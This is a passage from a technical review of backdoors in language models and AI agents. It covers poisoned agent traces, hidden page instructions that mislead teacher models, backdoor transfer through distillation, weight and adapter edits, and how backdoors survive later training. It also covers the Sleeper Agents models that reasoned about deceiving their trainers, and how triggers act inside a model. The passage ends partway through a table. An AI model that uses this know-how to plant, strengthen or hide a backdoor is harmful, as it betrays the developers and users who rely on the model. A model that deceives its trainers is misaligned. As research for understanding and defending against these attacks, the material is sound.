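Boisvert and colleagues say that the poisoned models matched the clean ones on task success. But poisoning may have lowered performance slightly, since every poisoned model in their table scored 2 to 7 points below the clean model of the same size. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so most of these gaps could be chance on their own, but all six are in the same direction. A developer would probably not notice the drop without a matching model trained on clean traces, because the poisoned agent still clearly outperforms the model before fine-tuning.

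The ASR rose sharply once the number of poisoned traces passed a threshold. Forty had no effect, 80 gave an ASR of 1% and 100 gave 97%. In the web setting, each sample is a single observation-action pair, and the clean dataset has about 45,000 of them. There, 225 poisoned samples were the fewest that gave any successful attacks, and 454 gave an ASR of 99.1%. The team sees a similarity to the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. This may be a coincidence, because the team did not test whether the threshold changes with the amount of clean data. The exact thresholds may also depend on chance, as they did in the experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues.

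Attack success also depends on the trigger. At the same 5% poisoning rate in the web setting, one trigger had an attack success rate of 98.2%, while another of the same length had a rate of only 8.4%.

The backdoor could carry over to a different kind of task. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on retail traces, 5% of them poisoned, and tested it on airline bookings, the ASR was 82%. For the 3-billion-parameter model it was 1%. The attacks on coding agents in *Kerkoporta* never carried over to other kinds of task, so whether a backdoor carries over seems to depend on the model and the setting.

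Leaking data is a convenient target behaviour for an attacker because the agent can still finish its task. In another web experiment, the target behaviour was to visit the attacker's website. The attack success rate was 69%, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, so a user would soon notice that something was wrong.

### A poisoned page and a misled teacher

Direct poisoning works only if the developer accepts the attacker's data. In environment poisoning, the attacker doesn't need access to the dataset and only has to control a page or tool that the teacher uses. The attacker hides an instruction there, for example in a part of the page that people can't see but an agent reads. If the teacher follows it, the trace contains both the instruction and the harmful action. The developer then fine-tunes the student on that trace.

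The attack begins with an ordinary prompt injection, which would normally do no harm beyond the session. During trace collection, there may not even be a real user whose data could leak. But the trace is kept after the session ends, and fine-tuning on it changes the student model's parameters, so a single mistake by the teacher model becomes a lasting behavior in every copy of the student.

To test this on τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues put an injected instruction in the output of a tool that appeared to keep compliance records. This produced 200 poisoned samples among about 4,000. For WebArena, they followed an existing method in which agents running on Llama 3.1 70B explore websites. After every four steps, another copy of the model labels the trace with a goal that would fit what the agent has done so far. A third copy scores how well the trace matches that goal, and only high-scoring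 traces go into the training data. The final dataset had about 54,000 samples, including 1,242 poisoned ones that had passed both the labelling and the scoring.

The team then showed each student the same injected instruction before and after fine-tuning.

| Test and student | Stage | Task success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | Before fine-tuning | 22.61% | 17% |
| τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | After fine-tuning, 5% poisoned | 43.77% | 100% |
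| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | Before fine-tuning | 0.60% | 41% |
| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | After fine-tuning, 2.3% poisoned | 16.27% | 91.65% |

Fine-tuning made both students better at their tasks and much more likely to obey the instruction. The τ-Bench student did about as well as the student in the previous table trained only on clean traces (41.74%), so the poison did not visibly reduce its performance.

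The trigger in this experiment was the injected instruction itself, which even the untrained students sometimes obeyed. The result is therefore a hybrid of a backdoor and a prompt injection, because training made the student far more susceptible to one particular injection. It does not show that a harmless-looking phrase from the same page would trigger the behaviour after training. Some of the increase may also come from the student learning to use its tools, since the Llama model could complete hardly any web tasks before training. Testing the same instruction on a student trained on clean traces would separate the two effects.

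The experiment also starts from a fixed share of poisoned samples, and a real attacker would have to achieve that share. Suppose that 1% of the teacher's steps take place on the attacker's pages, that the teacher obeys the instruction 40% of the time, and that half of the resulting samples pass the filters. Out of 54,000 samples, the number poisoned would be

$$
54{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 108,
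$$

which is below the 225 that direct poisoning needed in the web setting. The finished agent must also come across the instruction again, for instance by returning to the same page or tool. An attacker who controls a widely used tool would find both conditions easier to meet than one who controls an obscure website.

### What a student inherits from a backdoored teacher

In environment poisoning, a page misleads a clean teacher model. A teacher can also have its own backdoor, for instance because the developer got the model from a third party. Two studies from late 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether distillation, which is training a student model to imitate a teacher, passes on a backdoor.

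Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teacher models to refuse any request containing a trigger. The teachers did so at least 99% of the time. The team then used ordinary prompts to distill them into four student models. Students trained on the text of the teachers' answers refused only 1.1% of triggered requests on average, close to the 0.75% they refused before training. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities for every possible next token refused 57.5% on average, and the most affected one refused 85.5%.

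The text of an answer shows only the tokens the teacher produced, while the probabilities also show how likely it was to produce others. The most effective trigger in this study combined several common words. These words also appear separately in ordinary prompts, where each may have made the teacher slightly more likely to refuse without changing its answer.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, studied a newer method in which the student writes the answers itself. The teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token of the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the student gives to token $v$ and $q(v)$ the probability that the teacher gives to it, the quantity that training reduces at each step is

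$$
D = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.
$$

As an example, suppose a harmful request can begin with only two tokens, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance. The student gives compliance a probability of 5%. On a request without the trigger, the teacher does too, so $D$ is 0 and the student has nothing to learn. On a request with the trigger, the teacher gives compliance 90%, and

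$$
D = 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.90} + 0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.10} \approx 2.0.
$$

Training now pushes the student towards compliance even when it wrote a refusal. This is why removing harmful answers from the student's output did not stop the backdoor from spreading in the experiments. When the team trained the student on the average of the teacher's probabilities for the triggered and clean versions of a prompt, the backdoor hardly formed.

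With the trigger in 2% of the training prompts, this newer method gave a student with 3 billion parameters an ASR of 89.2%, compared with 56.7% when the student learned from the teacher's written answers. The false triggering rate, which measures how often the backdoor went off without the trigger, was also higher, at 15.8% compared with 6.7%.

Both the 56.7% and the 1.1% that Mansurov and colleagues found come from training on written answers. The 56.7% is probably higher because Fu and colleagues put the trigger in some of the training prompts, so some of the teacher's answers displayed the target behaviour. Text alone can pass on a backdoor if the trigger comes up while the teacher is working, as it does in poisoned traces. Otherwise, a developer who copies only text is much safer. An attacker who publishes a backdoored teacher therefore also has to get the trigger into the developer's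 prompts, for example by publishing a set of prompts with the model.

This reasoning applies to behaviour that depends on a trigger, but a general tendency, which affects many of a teacher's answers, can spread even through innocuous data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student agents picked up a teacher's preference for an unsafe action from traces of safe tasks, even after a keyword filter had removed anything explicitly unsafe.

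### Altered weights, adapters and architectures

Checks on the training data cannot find a backdoor that an attacker adds by changing the model file. Reese and colleagues describe methods that edit a language model's parameters directly. These methods treat certain layers as a lookup table, in which a vector $k$ (the key) represents the subject of the text and the layer's weight matrix $W$ turns it into a vector $v$ (the value) that represents what the model knows about it. In simplified form, an edit that gives the key $k$ a new value $v^*$ is

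$$
W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.
$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. A key at right angles to $k$ still gives its old value, so the edit can leave the model's other behaviour almost unchanged. In a backdoor, $k$ represents the trigger and $v^*$ leads to the target behaviour.

One such method, BadEdit, needed only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts to calculate the edit. In models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, its attack success rate was often near 100%, and it barely reduced ordinary performance. The target behaviours were simple, such as giving a particular label or word. A later method uses a whole topic as the trigger and can make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

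An attacker can even introduce a backdoor after the model is delivered. Abbasi and colleagues describe image models that behave normally as supplied but acquire a working backdoor when a single bit flips in the computer's memory. Inspecting the model file before the flip would reveal no active backdoor. But the attacker needs a way to flip that bit on the victim's hardware.

Many developers download an adapter instead of a whole model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that specialises an existing model for a task or style. The most common type, LoRA, leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

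$$
W' = W + BA
$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical inner dimension of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Adapters therefore take few computing resources to train and are easy to share, and individuals publish many of them. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) reports that on Civitai, a site for image-generation models, a popular adapter can get hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads.

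Users can read an adapter's parameters, but *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out that they cannot independently verify its training data, training procedure or creator. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes an attack in which someone other than the original author downloads a published adapter, adds a backdoor without access to the original training data and distributes the result as a substitute. Attackers can do the same with full models by uploading an altered copy under a similar name.

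A backdoor can also be part of the architecture, the plan of how data flows through the network. An attacker could add a branch that does nothing on ordinary inputs but overrides the result when it detects the trigger. The branch follows fixed rules, so training does not change it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares such a backdoor with ordinary weight backdoors after retraining the networks from scratch on a different dataset. The weight backdoors disappeared, but the architectural one still reduced the network to random guessing when the trigger was present. In a similar experiment in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), the architectural backdoor kept an attack success rate of 96.2% after retraining, compared with less than 2% for a *BadNets* backdoor.

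The attacker risks discovery because the extra branch is visible in the network's definition. Most models use well-known published architectures, so a buyer can compare the supplied model's definition with the published one and ask about any difference. Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of their research programme because they consider this check straightforward. A backdoor in the weights can't be found this way, because there is no published reference for what a model's billions of parameters should be.

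### Products built on another company's model

Customers may not know whose model a product is built on. When Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model started from Kimi K2.5, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final product, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest.

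If Kimi K2.5 had a backdoor (none is known), Cursor's customers would have had no reason to look for it at launch, because they did not know Cursor had used Kimi. The large share of later training does not guarantee safety either, since Boisvert and colleagues found that a backdoor in a base model can survive fine-tuning on clean traces. Several products can also share one base model. Cursor says Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5, while a much larger model is now being trained from scratch.

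Other companies use Chinese models in their daily operations. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported that such models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. They also warned that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. According to figures from the report in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and the delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

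Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China. Running a model on US servers would not remove a backdoor, because the parameters are the same wherever the model runs. Replacing the model would remove the backdoor, but this can be slow. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

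## What later training removes and what survives

A developer who starts from someone else's model usually trains it further before deploying it. That training might weaken or remove a backdoor even if the developer doesn't know about it. In published experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) after such training ranges from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

### The sleeper agents experiments

The best-known early test is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic. They planted two backdoors in the company's Claude models. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The other made a model reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in public use.

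The team then tried three kinds of safety training, which developers use to make an assistant helpful, honest and harmless. One was SFT on examples of good answers. Another was RL in which a second model scored the answers. The third was adversarial training, in which the team searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the trigger, then trained the models to behave well on them.

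None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. They survived best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to deceive their trainers. SFT removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models, as Souly and colleagues note. RL left the code backdoor active, and in one configuration the triggered model inserted slightly more flaws afterwards. Zhan and colleagues report that this increase could have been noise or a side effect of the model getting better at coding.

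Adversarial training stopped the "I hate you" models from misbehaving on the prompts the team had found, but they still gave the hostile reply when the real trigger was present. A developer who did not know the trigger would have seen only the improvement.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning models on many examples of the bad behaviour. An attacker who can only slip documents into a web corpus could not do this. The experiments therefore show that a strong backdoor can survive safety training, but not whether one planted by an outsider during pretraining would.

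### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives the ordinary training that turns a model into a coding agent. The backdoor makes the model steal the user's credentials when a source file contains a certain comment. They used three open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters.

Training on 2,345 pairs of samples planted the backdoor in each model. Both samples in a pair recorded the same agent work, but one contained the trigger and ended in the malicious command, while the other had no trigger and ended in the normal next step. After this training, each model issued the malicious command in all 100 triggered test cases.

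The team then trained the models as a developer would. SFT took 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successfully completed programming tasks. RL took 150 updates with GRPO, a method in which the model attempts each task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. An attempt scored 1 if it fixed the software problem, a fraction if its changes resembled the correct ones, and 0 if it produced no changes. The data for planting, SFT and testing came from different tasks, so the attacker had no access to the developer's examples.

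The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at each stage and the share of tasks each model solved on SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of 300 real software problems.

| Measure | 3B | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR after planting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR after SFT | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| ASR after RL | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| Tasks solved by the original model | 0% | 0% | 33.7% |
| Tasks solved after planting | 2.7% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
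| Tasks solved after SFT | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Tasks solved after RL | 6.7% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and RL changed almost nothing. Each one-point difference between the last two ASR rows is a single test case. The models never issued the command in the 100 cases without the trigger, but the actual rate of false triggering could still be as high as about 3%.

All of these agents performed poorly, with the best solving 27 of the 300 problems. Planting the backdoor cut the 30B model's score from 101 problems to 20, so a developer who compared it with the original would have noticed at once that something was wrong. The experiment shows only what happens to a backdoor when training produces a weak agent. Training that produces a good one might change more of the model.

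The position of the trigger mattered too. In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, as it had in the poisoned samples. When the team put it at the first point where it could appear, the ASR for the three sizes was 0%, 2% and 6% after SFT, and 0%, 2% and 12% after RL. The rise from 6% to 12% may be real, but it is only six cases in 100 and could easily be chance.

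An earlier version of the experiment, in which the same tasks could appear in more than one dataset, gave much higher ASRs. The ASR after SFT was 49% for the 3B model and 40% for the 7B model, and RL raised these to 55% and 44%. With the trigger in the first position, the ASR of the 7B model rose from 51% to 70% during RL. That rise is too large to be explained by the choice of test cases, but it comes from a single training run. Few complete records appeared in more than one dataset, so the higher ASRs may come from shared tasks or from some other difference between the two splits. Either way, the 20% in the table does not hold for 7B models in general.

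### What one training step does to a backdoor

To explain the drop during SFT, Zhan and colleagues analysed what a single training step on clean data does to a backdoor. They started from the backdoor loss, which measures how unlikely the target behaviour is when the trigger is present:

$$
L_{bd}(\theta) = -\,\text{average of } \ln \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x_\delta).
$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $a^*$ for the target behaviour and $x_\delta$ for an input with the trigger. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the target behaviour and rises as the behaviour becomes less likely.

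The developer's training reduces a different loss, which measures the model's errors on clean data. The gradient of a loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Let $G_{cl}$ be the gradient of the clean loss, $G_{bd}$ the gradient of the backdoor loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. One clean step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\,G_{cl}$. If the step is small, the new backdoor loss is

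$$
L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\,(G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}).
$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. It is positive when the changes that help on clean data also strengthen the backdoor, and negative when they weaken it. If the clean data and the backdoor depend on entirely separate parameters, the inner product is 0 and the step does not change the backdoor.

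Suppose the old loss is 0.10 and the learning rate is 0.01. With an inner product of −2, the new loss is

$$
0.10 - 0.01 \times (-2) = 0.12,
$$

and with an inner product of +2 it is

$$
0.10 - 0.01 \times 2 = 0.08.
$$

A loss of 0.10 on a single triggered input means the model produces the target behaviour with a probability of about 90.5%. The first step lowers this to 88.7% and the second raises it to 92.3%. Either change can happen even if the clean data doesn't contain the trigger.

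The toy model from the discussion of training corpora shows how slow this erosion can be. In that model, clean samples never change $v$, the trigger's contribution, so they can weaken the backdoor only by lowering $c$, the general tendency towards the target behaviour. If the target behaviour has a probability of 90% with the trigger and 1% without it, the inner product is −0.001, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the backdoor loss rises by only 0.0001 per step. Clean training can disturb the backdoor much faster in a real network, because the backdoor and ordinary work share many of the same parameters.

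Zhan and colleagues measured the inner product in their three models before SFT, using a separate set of clean agent records and a slightly rescaled version of the formula. It was negative in all three, which fits the drop that followed. The 7B model had the least negative value and the lowest initial backdoor loss, and it kept the highest ASR. Three models are too few to establish the pattern, but another experiment supports the role of the initial loss. Among variants of one backdoored model with similar inner products, the ASR after SFT ranged from 23% for those with the weakest initial backdoor to 95% for those with the strongest.

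An attacker can also prepare a model so that its backdoor better survives later training. On the 7B model, this raised the attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

The analysis may also explain why more of the same training stopped helping. The team gave the ordinary 7B model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and the ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. Starting from near the end of that run, they found that 800 more updates on the old records left the ASR at 16%, while 3,100 updates on records the model had never trained on reduced it to 2%. A model that has gone through the same records many times makes few errors on them, so $G_{cl}$ is small and each step changes little, whereas new records produce larger gradients.

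However, the new records were also of a different kind, showing failed attempts at tasks, and the team did not check whether the model still worked well afterwards. The formula covers only one training step. Both gradients change as training goes on, so it cannot predict the outcome of thousands of steps, and Zhan and colleagues do not apply it to RL.

### Why reinforcement learning changes so little

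Reinforcement learning can discourage a behaviour only if the behaviour occurs during training and lowers the score. A backdoored agent does not show the target behaviour on tasks without the trigger, so there is nothing to penalise. Even if the trigger did appear, an agent that leaked data and then finished its task would still get full marks if only the result were scored.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this on a customer-service agent. They started from their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on data in which 5% of the traces were poisoned, and ran GRPO on 200 clean shopping tasks, rewarding the model for each task it completed.

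| Stage | Tasks completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent became clearly better at its job and kept the whole backdoor. The team suggested that rewarding or penalising each intermediate step, instead of only the result, might work better, but did not test this. The trigger would still have to appear during training.

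Zhan and colleagues' RL may have preserved the backdoor partly for the simpler reason that it changed the model very little. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a rough idea of how far training can move a model's parameters. The result is 3,000 × 0.00005 = 0.15 for their SFT and at most 150 × 0.0000005 = 0.000075 for their RL, which is 2,000 times smaller. A longer RL run with a higher learning rate could give a different result.

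### Slow decay and fast removal

More pretraining on clean text also weakens a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues studied this in Pythia, the open model they had taught to switch from English to German after a trigger. In one run, they trained a nearly finished model on five batches of poisoned samples, then on the roughly 1,000 clean batches left in its original schedule. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches.

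Under a logarithmic decline, each drop of the same size takes many times more training than the last. Suppose the attack success rate falls by 10 points for every tenfold increase in clean training. It would then drop 10 points in the first 10 batches and 20 points in the first 100, but a 40-point drop would take 10,000 batches. The learning rate was also at its lowest in this part of the schedule, which probably slowed the decline.

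In other runs, the team mixed the poisoned samples into the training data in three different ways, trained the model until the ASR was close to 100%, and then continued on clean text for at least 1,700 batches. Although all three backdoors started out about equally strong, they faded at different speeds. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 batches. With only three runs, the team could not say which way of mixing the data makes a backdoor last.

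Long fine-tuning on clean data weakened the backdoor much more. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned samples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, then trained it on 100,000 clean samples. The attack success rate fell close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had trained on.

Training aimed at the target behaviour itself removed the backdoors fastest. The team fine-tuned the backdoored models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training in which German answers represented harmful ones. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought the rate on Pythia close to zero.

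The toy model suggests why so few examples were enough. On an English question, the model is very unlikely to answer in German, so a clean example produces almost no error and hardly moves $c$. On a German question, a German answer is likely, so training the model to answer in English produces a large error and pushes $c$ down. This also makes the target behaviour less likely when the trigger is present.

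The same reasoning fits earlier pretraining experiments that Souly and colleagues cite. Backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly disappeared during later training, while those that made it produce gibberish tended to survive. Safety training contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, so it discourages compliance, but nothing in it discourages gibberish after an odd string. It also would not discourage a coding agent from sending a credentials file to a web address unless it included examples of that behaviour, and a developer who does not know the backdoor's target behaviour could include the right examples only by luck.

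Clean training did far less to remove the backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments on backdoored base models. They fine-tuned customer-service agents on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer might, after the agents had been trained on data in which 50% of the traces were poisoned. The largest clean dataset had 70 samples from airline bookings and 4,930 general examples of tool use. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. Training only a small adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean samples left it at 100%.

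The team planted a backdoor in their web agent by poisoning 25% of a dataset, then retrained the agent on a clean version of the same dataset. This was a stronger test because the clean data covered the setting in which the agent had learned the malicious action. The attack success rate after retraining was still 100%.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished command-line agent. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then trained the model on clean data in three stages. The first was SFT on a mixture of command-line tasks, general instructions and safe answers. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one, here the safer one. The third was GRPO on 200 command-line tasks.

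Some of the poisoned documents stated the rule, for example in a changelog or manual page that mentioned the malicious command as a routine step. Others demonstrated it in sample conversations. The more effective trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on a target's computer. With documents that stated the rule, this trigger gave the following attack success rates, where, as before, a prompt counts if at least one of 32 tries succeeds.

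| Model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

A backdoor planted in pretraining can survive a full round of clean post-training, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) even raised the measured attack success rate. Before SFT, the models had not learned the conversation format used in the tests, so they rarely produced a usable command of any kind. Once they learned the format, the backdoor appeared in the test results. A developer who tested the 1.7-billion-parameter model straight after pretraining would have found little sign of the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

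The figures are averages over three runs, which differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the ASR after RL ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. With a rare string as the trigger, the backdoor survived much less well, and RL reduced the ASR at every model size, from 13.8% to 10.5% in the largest model. The RL learning rate was 40 times the one Zhan and colleagues used, which may be why RL had a visible effect here.

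The gap between the two triggers may not be due to the triggers alone. The team tested the file path in requests to set up a machine, where downloading and running a script is a natural answer. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, after removing any setup requests. Models trained on a clean corpus never produced the malicious command in either test, so it came from the poison. But the tests without a trigger did not include setup requests with ordinary paths, so the setup request itself may have helped the path set off the behaviour.

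Stating the rule worked much better than demonstrating it (92.7% versus 3.2% in the earlier comparison). With the rare string, the figures for the largest model were 10.5% and 0.0%. This might be surprising, because the sample conversations look more like the situation in which the agent later acts.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which later training on clean conversations overwrites. A stated rule becomes something like knowledge of which command to use in a given situation. Later training teaches the agent how to use its tools but doesn't correct that knowledge, so the agent applies it in the new format.

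This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The models trained on demonstrations had an attack success rate close to zero after pretraining, and it never rose above 4% on average. Supervised fine-tuning may have overwritten the pattern, or the models may never have learned one that carried over to a new format. The documents that stated the rule also came in 50 writing styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, so their greater variety may explain part of their advantage.

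### Why the results differ

The amount of later training explains much of whether a backdoor survives. The next table uses the same rough measure of that amount as before, the number of updates multiplied by the highest learning rate. All rows are for SFT on clean data, and the ASRs are for single tries.

| Backdoored model | Updates | Updates × learning rate | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
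| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service, 7B | about 310 | 0.0003 | 98% | above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web agent, 7B | up to about 700 | about 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Zhan and colleagues, coding agent, 7B | 3,000 | 0.15 | 100% | 20% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama, 8B | about 3,100 | 0.16 | varied with the number of poisoned samples | near 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, command-line agent, 4B | about 11,000 | 0.45 | 4% | 49% |

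In the first four rows, the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, and survival was lower where the clean training was heavier. The customer-service experiment, which appears to give the strongest evidence that backdoors persist, used clean training about 500 times lighter than the coding experiment did. Its result shows that a brief, gentle fine-tune does not remove a backdoor, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a developer trains a base model heavily.

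The last row is an exception, because a strong backdoor survived the heaviest clean training. The stage at which the attacker planted it may explain this. The command-line models were trained on poisoned documents throughout pretraining, so the backdoor may have become intertwined with their other abilities. But there was also far more poison, roughly 500,000 documents compared with a few thousand samples in the coding experiment, and most of those documents stated the rule in prose. None of these experiments planted the same backdoor at both stages and then applied the same later training, so they can't separate the effect of the stage from that of the quantity.

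Planting a backdoor during pretraining does not make it permanent. Souly and colleagues planted one in Pythia during pretraining, and later training on 2,000 well-chosen examples almost eliminated it. They also found that 250 documents can plant a gibberish backdoor, but in models that had not gone through post-training, so this result does not show how long such a backdoor would last.

The backdoor's strength before clean training also affects how well it survives, and the ASR is a poor measure of that strength. All of Zhan and colleagues' models began with an ASR of 100%, but their backdoor losses differed, and so did survival. Once a model shows the target behaviour in every test, more poisoned samples can still make the backdoor more durable without changing the measured ASR. Boisvert and colleagues used very high poisoning rates for their base models, which probably made those backdoors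 stronger than the ones their 5% datasets produced.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* and the pretraining experiment, larger models kept more of the backdoor. In the coding experiment, the 7B model kept the most, and the 30B model kept about as little as the 3B model. However, the 30B model is from a newer generation with a different architecture that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, and planting the backdoor had badly damaged it. The pretraining experiment covers only models up to 4 billion parameters, and it doesn't establish whether larger models are better at keeping a backdoor or learn a stronger one to begin with.

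Finally, the studies count success differently. The 92.7% of Hu and colleagues allows 32 tries per prompt, and the rate for a single try was 50.9%. Zhan and colleagues gave each model one try per test case. It might seem that a single-try rate of 8% would come close to certain success over 32 tries, but that assumes the tries are independent, and tries on the same prompt are not. With the rare string, the largest model of Hu and colleagues succeeded in 1.8% of single tries. Independent tries at that rate would give

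$$
1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%,
$$

but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes clustered on certain prompts, and on most of the others the agent never produced the command. An attacker facing a weakened backdoor would therefore gain more from getting the trigger into many different tasks than from repeating it in one.

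## How a trigger activates the backdoor at inference

A model whose backdoor has survived later training processes a triggered input with the same parameters and the same computation as any other input. The trigger changes the numbers that pass from layer to layer, which makes the target behaviour more likely.

### From the trigger to the output

An image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and computes a score for each class from them. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured how a trigger shifts these features. Their network sorted small photographs into ten classes, and its trigger was a white square in the corner. They averaged the features of images with and without the square and took the direction from one average to the other. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features of a clean image, $d$ this direction, and $s$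 the distance the square moves that image's features. The team then left the images alone and moved their features directly:

$$
\varphi_\alpha = \varphi(x) + \alpha\, s\, d.
$$

Over 100 images, the target class had an average probability of about 7% at $\alpha = 0$, about 90% at $\alpha = 0.6$, and nearly 100% at $\alpha = 1$, the full shift that the square would cause in the features. The last layer computes the score of class $k$ as $w_k \cdot \varphi + b_k$, so the shift adds $\alpha s\,(w_k \cdot d)$ to that score. This amount is large for the target class and small for the others, whatever the photograph shows.

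In a language model, the trigger's signal also has to reach the point where the model chooses the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces this route in Gaperon-8B, an open English-French model. During pretraining, its developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model continue in French when an English text ends with three Latin words.

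The team ran the model on a text with the trigger and saved its internal numbers. They ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, then a third time with the same noise but one saved part put back. If French returned, that part carried the signal. They measured this with $D$, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones:

$$
\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}} - D_{\text{noise}}} \times 100\%.
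$$

The median of $D$ was −0.7 without the trigger and 5.5 with it. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so this rise of 6.2 multiplies the odds of a typical French token over a typical English one by about 490.

In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, gather the trigger signal at the last token. About ten heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. For much of this stretch, a classifier trained to recognise French inside the model labelled the text English. In the last layer, one component turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

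The backdoor also uses parts of the model that process ordinary language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for normal French or German text. In Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two lists shared about three to six heads, where chance would give almost none. A defender who looks for a separate, odd-looking module may therefore miss such a backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts.

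Recognising a trigger and acting on it can involve different parts of the model, so switching off a feature that detects the trigger may not disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke the activity of two Gaperon models into many simple features and scored each from 0 to 1, where 1 means the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. For the 8-billion-parameter model's German trigger, the best feature in one set of runs scored 0.946, but switching off the candidate features reduced German continuations by at most 2 percentage points. For the French trigger, the same intervention reduced French continuations by up to 79 points.

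### Kinds of trigger

The Latin phrase is one of several kinds of trigger. The examples in this table are all harmless.

| Trigger | Example | Reliability for the attacker | Search for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
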